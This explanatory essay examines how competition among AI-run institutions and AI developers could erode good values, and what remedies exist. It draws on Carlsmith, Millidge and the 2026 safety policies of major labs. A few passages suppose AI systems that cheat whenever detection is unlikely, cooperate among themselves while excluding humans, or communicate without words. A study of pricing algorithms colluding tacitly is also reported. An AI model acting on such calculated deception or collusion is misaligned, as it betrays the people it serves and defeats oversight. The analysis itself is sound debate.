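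A civilisation with better values could also copy the locusts. It could burn what they burn for as long as there is new territory to win, and start to enjoy its resources only when there is none left. Its probes would need to carry an instruction to switch, which would take up almost no room. The drawback is that a great deal might be gone by then. In the worst case, each settlement burns everything around it once the frontier has moved on, and only the outermost settlements, with nowhere further to go, keep anything. If the civilisation fills a sphere in equal hops, the share of the volume that survives is

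- 87.5% if it takes two hops
- 27% if it takes ten
- 0.3% if it takes a thousand.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, assumes something closer to the last case. Short hops produce many generations of settlers, and selection among them determines how those at the frontier behave. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts this with settlement by long jumps, which takes few generations and gives selection less opportunity. Hanson (2008) adds that the mix of "personalities" at the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era.

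Much also depends on whether settlers can defend what they hold. If a small force can protect a galaxy, a patient civilisation can ignore faster-spreading rivals once it has settled there. If attackers have the advantage, it has to match those rivals' weapons as well as their speed.

Carlsmith doesn't assume that a world of locusts would be worthless. Locusts would have to build spaceships and outwit one another, so they would be extremely intelligent and might well be conscious. They might also vary as much as the species in a rainforest. He suggests that people would feel about such a world roughly as they feel about nature, which some find beautiful and others find full of suffering. But he thinks it is likely enough to be very bad that we shouldn't simply let it happen.

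### Other ways in which good values could lose

Some values rule out a winning strategy. An AI-run insurer that refuses to lie may lose contracts to one that lies, although it may also win customers who have learned to trust it. The problem is more serious when the most effective method is itself harmful. For example, AI workers might do their best work when they are terrified of failing. An owner who objected to their terror could match the output of a rival who relied on it only by terrifying her own workers, which would mean giving up the value she wanted to protect.

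The success of liberal democracies suggests that free societies compete well, but Carlsmith notes that this evidence covers only about a hundred years. It also comes from economies that depended on educated people who could quit or emigrate, and an economy run by AI might not depend on such people.

Having people to look after could put an institution at a disadvantage. Feeding and housing them should become affordable if the economy grows enough. A bill of €50 trillion a year is half of a €100 trillion economy, but only 0.05% of one a thousand times larger. Protecting them from attack may be harder. A rival with no people to look after could threaten to release a virus that was deadly to humans and harmless to machines, and its opponents could not make an equivalent threat.

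Rivals can also gain from persuasion and haste. Some ideas may spread more easily than better ones, so a group with appealing but harmful values could grow by converting others. Careful groups can lose ground to faster rivals while they think. For example, a civilisation might want to reflect for a century before launching any space probes. If a rival ten light-years away launched its own at once, at nearly the speed of light, they would reach that civilisation in little more than ten years.

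Carlsmith admits that he has made his task easier by choosing which values compete with good ones. Among so many possible sets of values, some are bound to have an advantage over good ones, and it matters much more whether anyone would build an AI that held them. Competitiveness also depends on the environment, as in Carlsmith's example of a shark that beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land.

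Selection can also favour some values that people admire. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that patient people save more and so come to own more. If two funds of €1 million both earn 5% a year, but one pays out 4% and the other 1%, then after a century the first holds about €2.7 million and the second about €50 million. People who care about future generations as much as their own have a reason to be this patient. But a miser or a fanatic can be just as patient, and the process won't have enough time to work if the important decisions come early. Forethought also warns that a society could fail to bring about a good future even if nearly everyone agreed on what that was, because evolutionary forces might determine the outcome instead of anyone's deliberation.

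### Did competition create human values?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge questioned the pessimists' starting point in a talk in San Diego in December 2025. He pointed out that living things have competed at the edge of survival for most of their history, and that this competition produced creatures that love their friends.

His first example is plankton, which drift in much the same water, live on the same sunlight and have almost no slack, yet no single perfect species has replaced the rest. An organism has limited energy, so getting better at one thing usually means getting worse at another. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising in eating it or resisting it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Small brewers similarly do well in the gaps in the market that large brewers leave.

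Millidge's argument needs a second step, because diversity isn't the same as having values. The second step is that people who worked together could defeat people who fought alone, and affection and loyalty helped them work together. Anger and envy helped them punish cheats and resist bullies. Cultures then turned these feelings into ideas such as duty, justice and eventually liberalism, which allows people who disagree to cooperate. Millidge thinks Alexander gives slack too much credit, because creatures freed from competition mostly drift at random and often end up with traits that nobody would value.

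The history fits this account fairly well, but the same competition also produced cruelty to outsiders, which helped groups grow. Millidge doesn't expect cooperation everywhere. He lists the conditions under which it evolves, and they would hold among AI systems to very different degrees.

*Similar power.* The strongest member of a group still has to bargain if the others can combine against it. An AI-run company with 30% of the world's computing power would have to bargain, but one with 60% might not. Millidge stresses that being more powerful than any single rival is far from being more powerful than all of them combined. This condition looks the least secure, because a successful AI can copy itself and does not face the rebellious generals and dishonest tax collectors who limited the size of human empires.

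People want many different things at different times, so they usually have something to trade. An AI system that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staplers have less to offer each other. AI systems that serve many human customers would probably have plenty to trade, and even the paperclip and stapler systems might merge into one that pursued both goals.

AI systems could be better than people at using memory, reputation and communication to cooperate. They could remember every past deal, share thoughts without turning them into words, and perhaps read one another's code for signs of deceit. However, a reputation works only if it stays attached to whoever earned it, and a program may easily come back under a new name. Paliskara and colleagues' experiments showed that good communication doesn't guarantee cooperation either.

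Much of human morality exists to prevent cheating. If AI systems could monitor one another perfectly, they might cooperate better than people ever have, but they would not need honesty as a virtue or anger at those who lack it.

People have too little computing power to work out the consequences of every theft, so they follow rules such as "thou shalt not steal". Such rules are useful when judgement is unreliable. If cheating a partner gains €10,000 and being caught costs €1 million, cheating pays only when the risk of being caught is below 1%. A trader who would be caught in one in ten of the cases they judge safe should never cheat. An AI that would be caught in only one in a thousand of the cases it judges safe would profit, on average, from cheating in them. Millidge accepts that such an AI might still behave well most of the time, but it would be calculating rather than acting on values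 in the usual sense.

Commenters on the talk thought he had missed something more basic. One distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from acting like a friend because it is useful. People drop useful habits when they stop being useful, for instance when someone shows them a better kind of appointment calendar. An AI that cooperated only because it was useful would betray its partner as soon as betrayal became more useful, and the commenter saw no friendship in that to preserve. Another observed that corporations already have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world with only corporations would be dead.

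AI systems could also cooperate with one another without including people. American farmers kept about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and took care of them because they needed the animals' labor. Farmers continued to cooperate with one another over the following decades, but by 1960, after tractors had taken over the work, about 3 million of the animals were left.

In his replies, Millidge agreed with much of this. He said that competition can produce goodness, and once did, but doesn't always, and that cooperation among AI systems might leave humans out. He wants developers to give as many AI systems as possible values that overlap with people's, rather than rely on competition to make them kind. Those systems would then have the motive and the numbers to stop the ones without such values.

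### Could values stop affecting who wins?

Values have affected success in the past partly because people can't easily set them aside. For example, someone who loves leisure usually takes some. A sufficiently disciplined AI could want one thing and do whatever wins in the meantime. If it could also build successors that wanted exactly what it wanted, its values would no longer affect how well it competed.

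Assadi gives several reasons to think that AI could keep its goals stable. Computers can correct copying errors, software doesn't age or die, and an operator could reset a system whose goals had drifted. If so, the share of resources devoted to each set of values when this became possible might last indefinitely. Competition would no longer erode good values, but it wouldn't eliminate bad ones either, so a paperclip maker that owned a tenth of the economy could keep it.

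The opposing view is that keeping values stable takes effort, which gives an advantage to institutions that don't bother. Carlsmith lists this as a possible handicap. Suppose two AI-run companies of equal size each raise their output by 10% with every new version of their software. One doesn't care whether new versions share its owners' aims, and releases one every four weeks. The other spends an extra week checking that they do. After 60 weeks, the careful company's output is 25% lower than its rival's, and after 300 weeks, or nearly six years, it is 76% lower.

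The gap stops widening if the companies run out of improvements, since there are no new versions to check. It also shrinks if checking takes less effort, or if careless companies sometimes release a version that ruins them. So the effort of keeping values stable should matter most while technology is changing fast, which is also when companies can win the largest shares.

Even if checking took no resources, values would still affect success in some cases. An AI that wants a beautiful world can wait until the competition is over to pursue it, but a refusal to lie or to run a frightened workforce limits how it can compete in the meantime. The strategy-stealing assumption is therefore more reassuring to people who care mainly about results than to people who think some acts are wrong whatever they achieve.

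Assadi doesn't estimate how likely an evolutionary future is. He names three things that could prevent one: a world government, strong agreements among many powers, or defences so good that each community can ignore its rivals. If the first had a 60% chance of being missing, and each of the others had the same chance given that those before it were missing, the probability that all three would be missing would be about 22%. Anyone who believes that competition must lead to an evolutionary future when all three are missing should put the risk at least that high. To dismiss the risk, they would have to be very confident that at least one of the three will exist.

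## What can hold competition in check, and at what cost?

Assadi's three safeguards would have to work worldwide, but most remedies for competition are more modest. Governments tax pollution, inspectors publish scores, rivals sign agreements and regulators block mergers. Each remedy suits a different problem. For example, a heavy fine for false passes might have made New York's garages stricter, but publishing their pass rates would not have.

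| Problem | Remedy | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm without a price** | Taxes, fees or liability | Someone who can measure the harm and trace it | The firm can't pay, or moves away |
| **Hidden quality** | Disclosure | Honest inspectors and buyers who care | Firms improve the score but not the product |
| **A multipolar trap** | A binding agreement | Few parties, verification and penalties | Cheats, holdouts and outsiders |
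| **A rival who won't agree** | Limits on entry or growth | A body stronger than the rival | Evasion, or abuse by the body itself |

### Prices and information

A government could charge each of the hundred fish farms on the lake €990 a month for releasing its waste, the amount that waste costs the other ninety-nine. An owner would then save €1,000 a month by installing a filter that costs €300 a month. If an awkward site raised one farm's filter cost to €1,500 a month, that farm would pay the fee and keep polluting, which would be cheaper overall than forcing it to stop. The government needs to know how much harm the waste does and who releases it, but not what a filter costs.

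Liability can also restrain firms by making them pay for damage after it happens, as long as they can pay. A company worth €10 million might run a process with a 1% chance each year of causing €1 billion of damage. A safeguard that removed the risk would cost €1 million a year and prevent an average of €10 million of damage a year. But the owners can lose only what the company is worth, so their expected loss is €100,000 a year, and they skip the safeguard. Compulsory insurance can help because it gives the insurer a reason to check the company's safeguards.

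Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants to keep liability for AI companies but thinks they need regulation too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability alone isn't enough. Liability would be especially hard to apply to a gradual loss of influence, because no court could determine how much influence over society a citizen lost when an insurer replaced its claims handlers with AI.

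Disclosure has a mixed record even where the harm is simple. In 1998 Los Angeles began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. But in 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found the same fall in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, and its end may explain the fall. The higher scores may not reflect better hygiene either, since an inspector who knows that a B will drive customers away may round it up to an A.

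### Agreements

Rivals in a trap gain from a binding agreement, but each gains more if the others sign and it doesn't. If *k* farms on the lake install filters, each of them pays €300 a month and saves €10*k*, so they come out ahead only if there are more than thirty of them. A farm that stays out saves the same €10*k* and pays nothing. A contract that takes effect only if all hundred farms sign removes the advantage of staying out, because an owner who refuses loses the €700 a month the deal would have brought him. But it also gives every owner a veto, so the last one to sign could demand a large part of the €69,300 a month that the other ninety-nine stand to gain.

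The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had unusually good conditions. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were being developed, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Scientists could check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising again, and they later traced much of the rise to eastern China, after which emissions fell. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it.

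A rival who only wants to grow, like the grocer with his branches or Carlsmith's locusts, has no reason to sign an agreement that limits growth. Others can limit his growth by law if they are strong enough. They can also make it expensive to stay out of the agreement, as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did and the global minimum tax does for tax havens.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that agreements to share power after the arrival of very capable AI are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. For example, two companies might have an even chance of winning €100 billion, with nothing for the loser. If both prefer a certain €50 billion to the gamble, they can agree now to split the prize. Once one company is clearly ahead, it would expect to lose money by splitting it equally. Even with an early agreement,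 somebody would have to make the winner pay, and by then the winner might be very powerful.

### Bargaining and monitoring with AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse also want people to build and test AI tools for making deals and collective decisions before AI progress speeds up. Negotiation is slow, and a hundred farms would need 4,950 separate negotiations if every pair had to reach a deal. AI agents could work through more offers than the owners would have time to discuss.

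Speed doesn't solve the problem of private information, though. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller know only their own figures, and it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary and self-financing procedure can secure every worthwhile deal, because each side can gain by misstating its figure. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are equally likely to lie anywhere between €0 and €100. A deal is then worth making half the time, but under the best possible procedure the two trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least €25, which happens 28% of the time. Nearly half of the worthwhile deals fail, but these are the ones with the smallest gains, so only about 16% of the possible gains are lost.

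An AI system might get round this theorem where a cleverer negotiator can't. If both sides trusted it to read their real accounts, it would remove the private information that the theorem depends on, and it could announce a price and reveal nothing else. The same idea could help with monitoring. An AI inspector could report only whether a rival's laboratory had kept to a limit, and the parties could then erase it, whereas a human inspector would leave knowing the laboratory's secrets. The parties would first have to satisfy themselves that nobody had tampered with the AI inspector, and it would still miss any work done on computers that the laboratory had not declared.

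Better bargaining can also hurt people who take no part in it. Emilio Calvano and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that fairly simple pricing algorithms in simulated markets learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

### Markets that measure something else

Edelman and colleagues want to change what markets and public bodies take into account. A record of someone's choices shows that she scrolled for an hour, but not whether she thought the hour well spent. In education, they argue, political pressure puts the focus on test scores, and voters never get to discuss whether they want schools to produce creative or well-rounded citizens.

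They propose building "thick models of value" into negotiation systems, markets and regulators. These models would record what people care about and why, and would separate lasting values from fads and addictions. An AI assistant asked about health, for example, might learn that the user wants vitality and joy more than the longest possible life. A market intermediary might pay a dating app only if its users said a year later that they were glad to have joined.

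The proposal addresses the gap between present wants and considered judgement, which taxes and agreements mostly don't address. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that it is still largely theoretical, with few working examples. It also wouldn't free a company from competitive pressure. A platform that took its users' deeper interests seriously could still lose revenue to one that kept them scrolling, unless users left the second platform or a law bound both. Somebody would also have to decide which wants count as addictions, and that would give them a lot of power over other people's lives.

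### AI developers

The companies that build the most advanced AI also compete with one another. Testing a model and guarding it against misuse takes time and money, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers that have published policies on severe risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all take account of what rivals do in their policies.

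In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an unconditional safety pledge. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's old policy set out the protections each level of capability would require and committed it to pause if it lacked them. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

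Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused and the rest did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence of a significant lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has that lead. If it has strong evidence that all its frontier competitors can make such a case, it will delay until it can make one too.

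Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation most like the one in the payoff table. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but does not commit to doing so. It also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that a release probably adds little risk if other public models are equally capable and have few protections.

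That reasoning can be right for each company and still lead to a bad result. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and a criminal can use any that is unguarded. When one company drops its safeguards, expected harm rises from 0 to 100. When the other four follow, it rises only to 104, so each of them can truthfully say that it added 1. But then no company can repair the damage alone, because restoring its own safeguards removes only 1, and all five would have to restore theirs together. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless developer limits how far safeguards fall, although "more" could mean only slightly more.

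In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision doesn't quite support the view that developers' safety commitments are worthless, which some observers reached after Anthropic's change earlier that year, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

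On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

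In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. If he is right, Anthropic probably also lost less than six weeks of its lead.

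He expects more from another of Amodei's measures, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to help develop the next one, because the wait applies to every new model, while a delay in training happens only once. If developers kept up the wait throughout a period of rapid progress, he estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants as a legal minimum, he estimates a delay of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. These estimates are very uncertain.

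Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also hopes that competition can raise standards. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this "race to the top" works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into the race to the top and the race for speed at the same time, and that even its own safety standards are far too low.

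A joint slowdown would achieve more than setting an example, but it carries a legal risk. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September 2026. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

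Governments could bind all the companies at once, but so far they have mostly asked for promises. At the end of September, President Trump and six American companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

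In November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. Neither did the United States or China, so the agreement can't do much about a race between those two leading countries.

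Amodei wants a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, as well as limits on speed. Lifland supports much of this but would rather cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research, and chips are easier to count than risks are to judge. They disagree more deeply about China. Amodei rejects a halt because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead, so he would pause research soon and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. The prospects for a deal are poor for now. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) describes Trump as unwilling to go much further.

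### The price of control

The subscribers' lawsuit reflects a reasonable fear, because an agreement to be careful can look much like an agreement to sell less. Dutch supermarkets, farmers and meat companies agreed to stop selling the cheapest factory-farmed chicken. The country's competition authority objected in 2015, after a survey suggested that shoppers would pay an extra 82 cents a kilo for better conditions, while the change would cost them €1.46 a kilo. Five years later, the authority reported that supermarkets had gone beyond the planned standard on their own. That supports leaving welfare standards to competition, but the authority's calculation counted the birds' suffering only to the extent that shoppers would pay to reduce it.

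Regulators can end up serving the companies they regulate. From 1938 the American Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. In forty years it did not let one new company join the major interstate airlines. The board did not control flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco, because they stayed within California, and in the early 1970s they cost about half as much as interstate flights of the same length. Rules for AI could protect today's leading companies in the same way if no other company could afford to comply. Anthropic itself asks regulators, in its policy, to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

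Central control can also hold back discovery. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe eventually grew rich because no empire reunited it after Rome fell. An explorer rejected by one ruler could try another, as Columbus did when Portugal refused him and Castile agreed. In fifteenth-century China, a single court could end the ocean voyages, and no rival Chinese state could continue them. But rivalry among European states also brought centuries of war, and Columbus's success was a catastrophe for the people he reached.

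Nick Bostrom gives the strongest reason to accept the risks of control. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he argues that some future invention might let a small group destroy a city cheaply. Only highly effective policing and global governance could then reliably prevent such attacks, though he grants that both would be dangerous. Bryan Caplan worries more about the controls themselves. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he notes that totalitarian states have softened when leaders died and their successors could see that freer countries were doing better. A world government would leave no freer countries for comparison, and one that used AI in place of soldiers would be even harder to resist.

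Each man fears a different irreversible disaster, and precautions against one can increase the risk of the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse would spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keep advanced AI available to many parties. This makes it harder for any one group to seize control, but it also means more parties would have to agree to slow down.

Narrow powers ease the conflict a little. An inspectorate that could only count chips and publish the totals would be of little use to a tyrant, but it couldn't stop a company that went over the limit either. A legislature could give another body the power to enforce the limit for five years at a time, so that officials had to justify each renewal, but the companies would lobby each time too.
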